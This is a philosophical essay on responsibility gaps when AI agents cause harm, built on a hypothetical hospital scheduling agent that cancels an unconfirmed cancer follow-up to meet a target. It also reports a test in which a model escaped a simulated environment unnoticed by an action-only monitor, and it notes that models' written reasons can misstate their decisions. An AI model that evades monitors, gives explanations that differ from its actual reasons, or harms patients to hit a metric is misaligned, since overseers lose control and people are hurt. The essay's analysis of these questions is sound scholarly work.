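Suppose the agent would not have cancelled the appointment without both the managers' target and a permission from the hospital's IT department. Changing either message would have prevented the harm, so the managers and the department each get a grade of 1. If two separate commands had each been enough to cancel the appointment, both would have had to change to prevent the harm, and each sender would get ½. The grades need not add up to 1, which fits Kiener's view that responsibility is not a pie. The system can also count an omission as a cause, such as the clerk's failure to order a halt when they had a duty to do so.

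Reading the log is not a reliable way to find what caused a failure. On an earlier benchmark of failures in groups of AI agents, the best methods that used a language model as a judge identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Du and Chen report that Audita cut the judges' error to about a third when groups of models solved school mathematics problems. They also built test cases from public records of robot accidents. Audita recovered exactly the responsibility they had planted in these cases, and it assigned no blame for genuine accidents, for which the judges always named someone. But Du and Chen knew that the records contained the causes they had planted, whereas a hospital would not know whether its records contained the cause of a failure.

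The guarantees hold only if the system can be re-run exactly, all influence passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a key. A hospital that uses a model on the AI laboratory's servers usually can't repeat a run exactly, so it would get a statistical estimate from many runs. And if a manager told the clerk in a corridor not to bother with the log that week, the record would not contain that instruction.

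Within these limits, re-running the agent gives the patient part of the causal explanation that seemed out of reach. Du and Chen treat a reference to an earlier message as an admission that the sender acted because of it. When the sender is a language model, that admission is just more model output, open to the same doubts as its written reasoning. Removing the earlier message and running the agent again is a better test. Without anyone having to understand the weights, the hospital might learn that the agent would have kept the appointment if the patient had confirmed it, or if its instructions had mentioned biopsies.

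A record of actions is less useful for catching trouble as it happens than for investigating it afterwards. In another AISI test that 凤凰网科技 describes, models tried to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try, and the researchers had switched off its safeguards. Someone investigating a known harm has an easier task than the monitor did, because she knows which outcome to work back from.

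Audita reports its findings under four headings from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm, so it can find that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference. Du and Chen intend the findings to inform human and legal judgment, not replace it. One reason is that the system finds a breach only when someone has violated a duty registered beforehand. If the hospital had never registered a duty to protect follow-up appointments, the audit could clear everyone of breach, and the patient could still ask the managers why they had made no such rule.

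## The gap argument tested on each kind of responsibility

According to the gap argument, the scheduling agent cannot be responsible for the patient's late diagnosis, and no human is responsible for it either. Each claim might be true for one kind of responsibility and false for another, so both should be tested separately for attributability, answerability and accountability. The claim about humans also depends on what they might be responsible *for*.

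### The decision, the conduct and the outcome

People at the hospital and the laboratory could be responsible for the decision to use the agent, for the agent's conduct (routinely cancelling unconfirmed follow-ups) or for the outcome (the late diagnosis). One of these can be bad without the others being bad. For example, a reckless decision may turn out well, and the agent could cancel follow-ups for months without harming anyone if the patients rebook.

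Answerability for the decisions is easy to establish. The managers chose the target, and the laboratory's staff chose to release the model. Both groups can give reasons for their choices, so Smith, Shoemaker and Kiener would count them as answerable for those choices, even if no one foresaw the cancellation.

The outcome is the hard case. If everyone took reasonable care, the late diagnosis reflects nobody's judgment, and the managers or the laboratory are answerable for it only under a theory of strict answerability.

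The agent's conduct falls in between. The managers never chose to cancel this patient's appointment, but they asked for a shorter list, and dropping unconfirmed appointments is an obvious way to get one. That gives Smith some reason to count them as answerable for the cancellations, even though they did not think of the method. If the agent had instead cancelled the appointments of everyone whose surname began with K, it would be much harder to find the managers' judgment in what it did.

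### Whether an agent has a character

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that AI systems are exempt from all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone only if it expresses what they care about or are committed to. Tollon thinks that AI systems care about nothing and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. He thinks disdain for an AI system is like saying that a car is refusing to start on purpose, which people sometimes do even though they know it makes no sense.

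The point about where an agent's values come from is weak. JoJo got his values from his father, but Watson still thought the cruelty was attributable to JoJo. Attributability depends on whether the agent has values now. Even if an AI agent feels nothing, and so has no cares in Shoemaker's sense, it may have a settled tendency to favour some results over others, which is at least similar to a commitment.

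An agent can also imitate a commitment by producing the right words. One way to tell an imitated commitment from a real one is to change the agent's circumstances. If the agent protects follow-up appointments only when its instructions mention patient safety, the tendency comes from the hospital's instructions. If it protects them under many differently worded instructions, even when this makes it miss its target and nothing suggests that anyone is checking, the tendency belongs to the model.

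The clinic's agent would probably fail this test, since it dropped follow-ups when doing so helped it meet its target. Failing would not make it callous, because indifference is a fault only in something that could have cared. We don't think worse of a thermostat for being indifferent to the people in the room. An agent that passed would have a stable disposition, but this would amount to a character only if having a character doesn't require feelings.

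### Whether a company has one

The same question arises for the hospital and the laboratory. An organisation has no feelings, but it can have commitments that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to use the agent only if long waits are doing serious harm *and* the agent is safe enough. Ahmed believes both. Beth believes the waits are harmful but doubts the agent is safe. Chris believes the agent is safe but doubts the waits do much harm.

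| | Waits do serious harm | Agent is safe enough | Use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Chris | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition separately, it will use the agent, even though two of its three members think it should not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can hold views that are not simply those of most of its members.

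A single vote is not enough to establish an organisation's character. What it spends money on, whom it promotes and what it does after a warning are better evidence. If the laboratory had three times released a model with a fault that its own testers had reported, under a different manager each time, the pattern would seem attributable to the laboratory more than to any of the managers. A published statement of values is much weaker evidence because, like an agent's expressions of concern, it takes almost no effort to produce.

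This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the laboratory's character but not the agent's. If lasting commitments without feelings are enough for a company to have a character, they should be enough for an agent that passes the test above. One could reply that people inside the company can question and change its commitments, whereas the agent has to work with the weights it was given. But then the company's character depends on its people, and we might as well judge them instead.

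On either view, we can still judge the managers' characters when their decision shows what they care about. When it doesn't, nobody's character explains the harm. This is hardly a gap, because although we may need an explanation, an apology or someone to blame for a late diagnosis, we don't need anyone to have been a bad person.

### An agent that can say why

On answerability, Tollon argues that AI systems have no judgment for anyone to assess. They can at most supply technical explanations of what happened inside them, and a human has to supply any justification. When a doctor acts on a program's advice, the judgment is the doctor's.

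Part of this argument is now out of date. Someone can ask an agent built on a language model why it cancelled an appointment instead of flagging it, and get an answer that lists considerations on both sides and identifies which was weightier. This answer has the form that Shoemaker's theory requires. But it may have little to do with the decision, since a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced the decision.

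One way to test the agent's answer is to treat it as a prediction. Suppose the agent says that it cancelled an appointment because the patient had not confirmed, and that a recent biopsy would have outweighed this. The hospital can add a biopsy to the record and run the agent again. If the agent keeps the appointment, and its other claims hold up in the same way, these considerations affect its decisions as it says. If it cancels anyway, it was only imitating the way people justify themselves.

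An agent that passed this test would still not be fully answerable. An answerable person can also recognise that she gave a consideration too little weight and decide differently next time, which is what Shoemaker means by regret. An agent may agree that follow-ups matter more than it had assumed, then cancel another one the next morning because it kept nothing from the conversation. An agent with memory might do better, and one could test this by checking whether it applies a criticism it has accepted to cases the criticism didn't mention. If it did so reliably, it would be harder to explain what its judgment lacked.

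*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) explores whether some machines could meet people's demands for answers even though they are not truly answerable. Tigard argues only that making machines better at answering might solve some problems, even if it creates others, and not that we should hold machines responsible in this way. He starts from John Danaher's worry that automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens to them, which they need to live meaningful lives. Tigard thinks devices that behave in unexplained ways cut this connection on a small scale every day. He proposes designing robotic assistants and personal AI programs for "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise when a person wants an answer and to respond. He directs the demand for answers at the device because people deal with it daily and rarely meet its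 developers.

Such answers can be simple, as in Tollon's example of a streaming service that tells a viewer whether its suggestions come from what she has watched or from a sponsorship deal. Tollon also warns that a company could use psychologically satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in its design. If the agent politely told the patient that she had not confirmed her appointment, the answer might be true and helpful, but it might also discourage her from asking the managers why an unconfirmed appointment was so easy to lose.

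In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf goes further and argues that we can meaningfully treat care robots as answerable, though not as accountable. He divides answerability into a subjective dimension, the actor's own reasons and justifications, and an objective one, whether the explanation is comprehensible and morally good. He thinks people in care may be entitled to demand explanations from a robot, although current robots can meet the sincerity requirement only in a minimal sense.

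The objective dimension does not distinguish a robot from a well-written leaflet, which can also give a clear explanation on good moral grounds. The subjective dimension makes an answer somebody's own, and robots are weakest on it. It also seems more accurate to say the patient has a claim against the care home, which ought to provide a robot that explains itself. If the robot stayed silent, she would complain to the care home.

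Current agents are probably not answerable, though this is less obvious than it was in 2022. The claim that no *human* is answerable is false for the decision and doubtful for the agent's conduct. For an outcome that was nobody's fault, the claim is true only if strict answerability is mistaken.

### Being angry with a machine

On accountability, Tollon imagines his phone reporting an error just as he is about to order discounted running shoes. He may be angry because the phone has frustrated his goal, but it would be absurd to want revenge on it. Agential anger, as he calls it, is a response to someone's failure to consider other people's interests, and it includes a demand that the person appreciate that they did wrong. Tollon argues that current AI systems cannot weigh interests in this way or take the perspective of someone they have harmed.

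Current agents can at least imitate both. An agent can describe how frightening a delayed cancer diagnosis would be, and the hospital could test whether the description affects what the agent does. But on Shoemaker's view, accountability requires empathy. An agent's apology is poor evidence of empathy, because the underlying model was trained on a vast amount of writing by people who were sorry and can reproduce how they wrote.

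*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a humanlike robot that falls down the stairs and cries out without being in pain. It then describes a scientist replacing a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that send the same signals, which suggests that we should not rule out pain in machines. If both examples are right, we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour or material whether it feels anything. We would have to look for the internal processes that produce feeling, and nobody yet knows which ones do.

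Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think we should stop asking what an AI system really is. In their view, communities confer responsibilities on things to solve practical problems. Maritime law lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. Similarly, an AI agent that earned enough to pay for its servers might keep running after its owner died. A state could require such agents to register and to hold money or insurance that a court could seize, although a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under a new identity.

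This is a sensible proposal about liability, but it does not make the agent accountable in Shoemaker's sense. Leibo and colleagues would dismiss the difference if it had no practical consequences, but it has one for the patient, who could receive compensation from the agent's funds without anyone acknowledging what happened to her. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also looks for ways to hold machines responsible, and admits that this responsibility will differ from the robust kind we assign to people. He points out that we already fine corporations, although a corporation could not plausibly respond to punishment as a person does.

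Tollon concludes that AI systems do not undermine our practices of responsibility. This does not follow from the claim that they are exempt from responsibility, because that claim is also a premise of the gap argument. Tollon himself describes bystanders at a self-driving car crash whose anger has no fitting target. Removing the gap requires showing that a human is to blame.

### Whether some human is always to blame

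*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car are candidates for punishment when the machine causes harm, like someone who drives knowing that he may have an epileptic seizure. Neither can predict a particular accident, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and anyone who uses such a machine ought to know them. They can therefore weigh these risks against the benefits before deciding to use it.

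This argument would also make Kiener's lorry driver blameworthy, which he is not. He too knew that lorries sometimes kill children, weighed this (or could have) and drove anyway. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because he took a risk that he should not have taken. Knowingly accepting a risk makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable, and the gap argument concerns cases in which it was reasonable. The chapter also concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

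Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that partial or indirect control over what the machine does is enough, whereas Matthias seems to require full and direct control. Under an approach called meaningful human control, people who delegate tasks to an autonomous system remain in control of it if they design the whole arrangement, including its human staff and rules, to respond to human moral reasons. When such an arrangement causes morally unacceptable harm, one of the people who designed, ran or supervised it must have failed.

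But a well-designed arrangement can also fail through bad luck. Khomkhunsorn counts a harm as blameless when nobody intended it, nobody was negligent or reckless, and the accident was entirely beyond the person's control. On this view, every harm either involves a human failing or calls for no blame, so a blame gap cannot arise. Khomkhunsorn denies the gap by rejecting the premise that someone must be responsible for a faultless harm, which leaves the patient with nobody to blame.

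Khomkhunsorn also sets the knowledge condition aside, arguing that the dangers of autonomous cars and weapons should be foreseeable. This is reasonable for machines whose typical accidents are well known, but much less so for a general-purpose agent that might write to a court and delay a stranger's trial.

Tigard denies the gap for another reason. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that a pluralistic conception of responsibility, on which it can take more than one form, can deal with the gap. Yet Tigard grants that very often nobody deserves blame or punishment for a technological harm. His position is consistent if "no gap" means that some kind of responsibility is always available. Someone may be answerable, or may take responsibility while otherwise free of blame. But this does not imply that someone is always *accountable*, which was the main concern for Matthias and Sparrow.

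### Four gaps or two problems

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also separate several forms of responsibility in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, but they divide them differently and give some of the same terms different meanings.

| Their term | What they mean by it | Nearest of the three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Accountability |
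| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain her reasons and actions to others | Answerability |
| Public accountability | A public official's duty to explain her actions to a public forum | Answerability, with possible sanctions |
| Active responsibility | A duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm | None, since the duty comes before any harm |

Nothing on their list corresponds to attributability. The word "gap" also means different things in different rows of the table. In a culpability gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame, because AI has made the result harder to predict and control and so has given people new excuses. This is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But their example of a moral accountability gap is a doctor who cannot explain to her patient a diagnosis she reached with an AI system, though she still has a duty to do so.

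Active responsibility is similar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who has an obligation to limit the harm her products do to people's privacy or well-being, but sincerely believes that this isn't her job. The remedy for an unmet duty of this sort is training, time or pressure, but training after the event can't make a blameless person blameworthy.

Automation can also weaken public accountability. Officials who decided individual cases used to meet the citizens concerned. When software takes over these decisions, much of the officials' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not say why their software had failed. Officials still owed citizens an explanation but no longer knew the reasons,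 which were held by people who had no duty as public servants to give them.

Khomkhunsorn accepts most of this list but concludes that only the culpability gap is unreal. For Khomkhunsorn, the accountability gap appears when people stop experiencing an AI system's results as their own. They trust the system too much, watch it less and lose the skills they would need to correct it. The danger grows as the system gets more reliable. After the system has gone six months without a mistake, the clinic's clerk might approve the log each morning without feeling that he was deciding anything.

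This serious problem probably causes more harm than any philosophical puzzle about blame. But Khomkhunsorn says that such a person may still be justifiably blamed for carelessness. The clerk is also still answerable, though he no longer notices it. Calling one gap unreal and the others real therefore compares two different problems: whether anyone meets the conditions for responsibility, and whether those who do act accordingly.

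### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some combinations of people and AI agents leave part of the responsibility with nobody. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and they allow AI agents to hold shares as well as people. If ρᵢ is the share that belongs to participant *i*, their four axioms are:

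1. **Attributability:** ρᵢ is above zero only if what *i* did affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given *i*'s action and what *i* knew at the time.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

"Attributability" here means causal contribution and has nothing to do with character.

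The theorem applies to feedback loops, in which an AI agent's output influences a person whose response then influences the agent. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest of these products. They argue that, for outcomes only the loop's participants can affect, nobody's foresight κᵢ can be greater than 1 − Λ.

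The rest is arithmetic. If no share can exceed 1 − Λ, then all the shares together cannot exceed *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is about 0.667 for a loop of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga give an invented example of trading agents and compliance officers in which Λ is 0.621, just below the threshold. If Λ rose to 0.7, the shares could add up to at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. Audits and explanations would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous. The theorem does not apply without a feedback loop, for instance when officials check an AI system's drafts but the system never receives their responses.

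The theorem allows machines to hold shares of responsibility. If we assume instead that they cannot, the problem arises at a much lower Λ. In another example, a physician works in a loop with a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender, and Λ is only 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as unproblematic. But if neither model can be responsible, the physician is the only candidate, and her share cannot exceed 0.825. On this assumption, when only one human is in the loop, some responsibility is left over whenever Λ is above zero.

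The axioms are too demanding, however. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. The chance of death was one in six, so the foreseeability bound limits the man's share of responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else was involved, so the other five-sixths falls on no one. If the axioms conflict in such a plain case of recklessness, their conflict in a feedback loop is not good evidence that AI has created a gap.

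The limit on foresight is also doubtful. An agent can be independent of its supervisor and still be predictable. If it cancels 95 per cent of unconfirmed appointments whatever the clerk believes or approves of, anyone who has watched it for a week can foresee the next cancellation. Independence limits what the clerk can infer about a particular occasion, but he can still know what usually happens.

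The axioms, even if we accept them, model something like the division of blame or compensation. They do not fit answerability because, as Kiener argues, two people can each owe a full answer for the same harm, even if neither foresaw it. They also do not fit attributability in the sense of character, since a decision reveals just as much about a manager when other people contribute to the result. Even some legal responsibility does not add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm.

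The impossibility also disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem therefore supports a gap in accountability only if blame is a fixed quantity that we must divide among individuals and the probability of a harm limits how much blame each can bear.

### Six verdicts

The verdicts below apply to the version of the clinic case in which everyone took reasonable care. Each depends on an assumption that some of the philosophers discussed above would reject.

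| | "The agent is not responsible" | "No human is responsible" |
|---|---|---|
| **Attributability** | Probably true, assuming that a character requires feelings as well as stable preferences. | False if the decision to use the agent shows what the managers care about. Otherwise true, but no gap follows, assuming that a harm does not call for a bad character behind it. |
| **Answerability** | Probably true of current agents, assuming that an answerable agent must be able to learn from criticism as well as report its reasons. | False about the decision. False about the late diagnosis only on the assumption that people can be answerable without fault. |
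| **Accountability** | True as far as anyone can tell, assuming that blame seeks acknowledgement from someone who can understand the harm. | True, assuming that blame requires fault. This leaves a gap only if a faultless harm can still call for blame. |

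## Whether it matters if no one can be blamed

Suppose the managers and the laboratory answer all the patient's questions about her late diagnosis, and a thorough inquiry finds that nobody was at fault. Having no one to blame then matters only if she or the public still lacks something worth having.

### The retribution gap

The legal scholar John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will lack someone to punish. He distinguishes this from a lack of compensation, which lawmakers can deal with fairly easily through strict liability or a public insurance fund. Those measures would still leave no one who deserves punishment.

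Danaher starts from the psychological claim that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. He expects robots to cause more of the harm as they take over more activities. But often neither the robots nor their makers will be culpable, for much the same reasons that Matthias and Sparrow gave. People will then want to punish someone and find no fitting target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

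In experiments he cites, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. The psychologists Carlsmith and Darley also found that people fit punishments to how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the offender was. Some people who say they favour deterrence do this in practice.

These findings partly count against Danaher's prediction. If the wish to punish depends on how blameworthy someone seems, it should weaken once people learn that the managers were careful. It would last mainly among people who had heard no explanation or didn't believe the one they heard.

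Danaher accepts that a strict retributivist has no grounds for complaint, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. His concern is the risk that frustrated people may turn on a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He adds that having no one to punish could help reformers who want criminal justice to reduce harm rather than give people what they deserve. None of these social effects implies that the patient is owed someone to blame.

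Punishing the hospital as an organisation might not satisfy people either. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined. The comparison is imperfect, because many people believed the bankers had done wrong.

Lawmakers could instead make senior managers answer for a company's robots as commanders answer for their troops. But if someone must always be punished, it will sometimes be a person who doesn't deserve it. Danaher warns of this with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines during the Second World War, even though communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

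### Blaming the machine

People might satisfy the desire to punish by attacking the machine. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty thrashing his broken-down car with a branch in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*. Experiments suggest that people do hold robots responsible to some extent. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Hinds and colleagues (2004) found that people held a robot less responsible when it looked less human.

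A robot's appearance and whether it explains itself have no bearing on whether it could be culpable, so judgments based on these features are poor evidence about who deserves blame. Manufacturers also control these features, and Danaher worries that companies could design robots to attract blame that belongs to the company. A hospital could do something similar by giving its scheduling agent a name, a face and an apologetic manner.

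The experiments measured how much responsibility people assigned but not whether assigning it satisfied them, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) cites research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people see human behaviour as a choice made for reasons and a computer's behaviour as the result of causes. Someone who sees the agent's behaviour as caused rather than chosen may shout at the agent and still want to know which person let it cancel appointments.

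### Protest and deterrence

Blame may do more than satisfy a desire. Smith and Talbert have both defended the view, surveyed by Gogoshin, that blame is a form of protest. On this view, a wrongdoer's conduct implies that the victim's interests can be ignored. The victim uses blame to challenge that claim and seek acknowledgement from the wrongdoer or from other people. Blaming the dead can also make sense on this view, because other people can give this acknowledgement.

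If a callous manager had set the target, the patient would have such a claim to challenge. But the managers were careful and made no such claim, so she has none to protest against and loses nothing by being unable to blame them.

Another reason to want someone to blame is deterrence. Daniel Dennett argues that the threat of punishment keeps ordinary, roughly rational people from doing wrong. But punishing careful managers would only teach other managers to avoid AI agents or to take more care than is reasonable. Managers act better when they expect to be blamed for carelessness, and they will still expect this even if no one is blamed for an occasional accident that was nobody's fault.

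False claims that a harm was nobody's fault can weaken deterrence by letting careless managers pass for careful ones. An AI agent's behaviour is hard to predict, so "nobody could have foreseen this" will often sound plausible even when somebody did foresee it. Investigators can reduce this danger by finding out what people knew, without blaming anyone who was innocent.

### Making sense of an injury

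*Hermeneutic Harm, Epistemic Injustice, and Disrupted Sense-Making* (2026), by Tollon and Sasha Smit, discusses another possible loss, hermeneutic harm. This is the harm of being unable to make sense of what has happened to you.

The patient could suffer this harm even if everyone was careful. She would know what to think if a clerk had cancelled her appointment out of spite, or if a flood had closed the clinic. The agent's cancellation fits neither case, because it looks like a decision about her but no person made it. She may keep asking why someone did this to her.

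Blaming someone would give her a story, but a false one if that person was careful. A good explanation would help more. She might learn, for example, why the managers thought the agent was safe, and that it would have kept her appointment if its instructions had mentioned biopsies. Even if she understands every step, she may still find it senseless that her illness went untreated because of a setting in a booking system. This loss is not a need for blame, though of the losses considered so far it is the most likely to remain when nobody is at fault.

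### Decisions that someone should own

A responsible person may also be missing before any harm occurs. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions need a moral agent who owns them, even if an AI system would decide correctly. She means decisions that affect someone's life or liberty and are made by people with a special duty to that person, such as a judge passing sentence or a doctor treating a patient.

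Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, and every expert agrees with the refusal. Susienka thinks the patient still deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for her life and tells her so. Otherwise she is denied what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to her being a person. Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves, because they stop taking responsibility for one another. She proposes a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones.

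If nobody considered the patient when it mattered, neither blame nor a later explanation can change that. Even an excellent system for giving answers afterwards would therefore leave out the consideration at issue in Susienka's argument.

It applies awkwardly to the clinic, though. Cancelling an unconfirmed appointment looks like routine administration, and a clerk may have done it without considering the patient before the hospital bought the agent. But someone needed to be responsible for deciding whether a patient who might have cancer could safely miss a follow-up. If a doctor used to make that decision and nobody did once the agent arrived, the hospital took away something valuable. If nobody had ever made it, the failure began before the hospital bought the agent.

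A human decision may also give the patient less than Susienka hopes, because a doctor who signs forty refusals in a morning may not bear the moral weight of any of them. A right to a human decision would protect what Susienka values only if it included enough time for someone to think about the case.

### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher later welcomed some responsibility gaps, for almost the opposite reason. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) begins with choices in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. For example, a doctor may have only one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whichever patient she saves, she has failed the other, and Danaher calls what lingers a moral remainder.

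He takes this idea from Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you believe you married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday. If you want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, you can go to Aruba and still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires.

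Danaher describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They deny the conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the result. Handing it to another person may only shift the distress to them. For example, Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it causes less suffering. But people are fully relieved only if nobody then holds them responsible for what the machine chose.

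He limits the proposal to choices that really are tragic and to machines that reliably take the competing values into account. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility for the outcome. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be faultless whatever they think of the division, and the arrangement works only if that decision is kept separate from the decision about how to divide the field.

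He also replies that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. But this weakens the case for using a machine. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame for choosing between two patients, we could stop blaming her. The machine would then be useful only because people go on blaming doctors unfairly, and because doctors feel guilty whatever others say.

Danaher's and Susienka's arguments both apply to the ventilator case. Danaher treats the doctor's distress as a burden that a machine could remove, while Susienka sees having someone feel the weight of the choice as part of what the patients deserve. A hospital could partly satisfy both. A committee could set the rule in advance so that no doctor has to choose alone, and a doctor who knows the patients could apply it and explain it to their families.

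Danaher goes too far when he adds that we might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it hides how it trades one value against another. We can relieve the doctor of blame and still give the families reasons, but only if the trade-off isn't hidden.

His argument doesn't excuse the clinic's managers either. Sharing too few appointments among too many patients may well be a tragic choice, but the managers asked the agent only to shorten a list, not to weigh one patient's claim against another's.

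### Doubts about blame

Peter Königs (2022) argues that those who worry about responsibility gaps have the burden of showing that the gaps occur and that they matter. Danaher fears that people will lose faith in the law. According to Gogoshin, Königs replies that courts can impose sanctions for forward-looking reasons, such as preventing further harm, and that these sanctions can satisfy the public's desire for justice.

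This works well for some sanctions. A regulator could ban the hospital from using the agent until it had protected follow-up appointments, and the patient might feel that someone had taken her injury seriously. But a ban won't satisfy a public that wants to see a guilty person suffer. If the court punishes an innocent manager to calm people down, it makes the manager a scapegoat, which is what Danaher feared.

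Gogoshin doubts that blame is worth protecting at all. The supposed gap is not unique to AI, because people also often lack full control over their actions. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, similarly call the control and epistemic conditions "a red herring", because cognitive science shows that individual humans have much the same difficulty meeting them.

Blame can also make people behave worse. Gogoshin cites research suggesting that it hinders recovery from addiction and can undermine the motivation to behave morally. People may learn to avoid blame instead of harm, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine. People who are poor or in prison may be unable to make the amends others demand, and then face more blame for failing to.

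Gogoshin's main examples of a better approach come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early factories, managers fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid them. Small faults became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. Toyota later treated reports of faults as useful and looked for causes in the whole system, and its cars became known for their quality. Air traffic controllers adopted a similar approach, and their error rate fell sharply.

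Toyota made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of its success came from dropping blame. It also began to listen to its workers and study the causes of faults. A company could do both and still dismiss someone who deliberately hid a dangerous defect. The examples support protecting people who report honest mistakes much more strongly than they support blaming nobody.

Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system decide in advance whether to use it, knowing its purpose and error rate. They could then accept some mistakes as necessary for progress. This would be a good answer to a patient who had taken part in the decision, or whose representatives had, but the clinic's patient first heard of the agent when it cancelled her appointment.

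### Kiener's claim in two versions of the clinic case

Kiener makes a more limited claim than Gogoshin. He argues that once there is a workable and fair scheme for making people answer, there will be "no need for further practices of blame". Such a scheme would show respect for those harmed, encourage people to take care and build trust in the technology. He allows that blame may still be warranted if the inquiry reveals fault. Anyone who believes in a responsibility gap must therefore explain what else we need once people have answered.

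In the first version of the clinic case, everyone takes reasonable care. The managers explain their decisions to the patient, admit that their agent caused the delay and change its instructions. Kiener's claim is plausible here. The patient may still need money and treatment, and she may never make sense of what happened, but blaming someone would not help with any of this.

The scheme of answers only partly explains this, though. Blaming these managers would be inappropriate because nobody was at fault. It would have been unfair even if they had refused to speak to her, although they could then be blamed for the refusal. The answers matter because they let her know that nobody was at fault and give her an acknowledgement she would otherwise lack.

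In the second version, a nurse had warned the managers three weeks earlier that the agent had cancelled a follow-up after a biopsy, and that she had caught the mistake only by luck. One manager replied that they would look into it after the quarterly figures were in. When the patient asks why nobody acted, he truthfully answers that he thought one case was not worth the delay.

He has now answered her fully: he has given his actual reason, and further questions might produce nothing new. But she has learned that he knew about a danger to patients like her and put the figures first. His candour has shown that her resentment is fitting. If he adds that he would do the same again, he makes things worse, though his answer is still complete.

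Kiener can accept this verdict, since the inquiry has revealed fault. But then his claim is mainly that people should ask for answers first and blame only if the answers justify it. That is a sensible rule for hospitals and newspapers. It does not show that answers can replace blame when someone deserves it. When nobody deserves blame, anyone who thinks blame requires fault already had a reason not to blame.

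The rule also depends on the inquiry finding the relevant evidence. If the manager had deleted the nurse's message and the nurse had since left the hospital, the second version could look the same as the first. The patient would then hear that everyone had been careful and have no reason to doubt it.

### Whether answers are too cheap

A hospital might prefer to answer for the late diagnosis rather than change its target. It could publish a long account and express deep regret. Gogoshin doubts that apologies achieve much even between individuals. A person may apologise only to save a friendship or a job, nobody can produce real remorse on demand, and companies are even more used to apologising without it.

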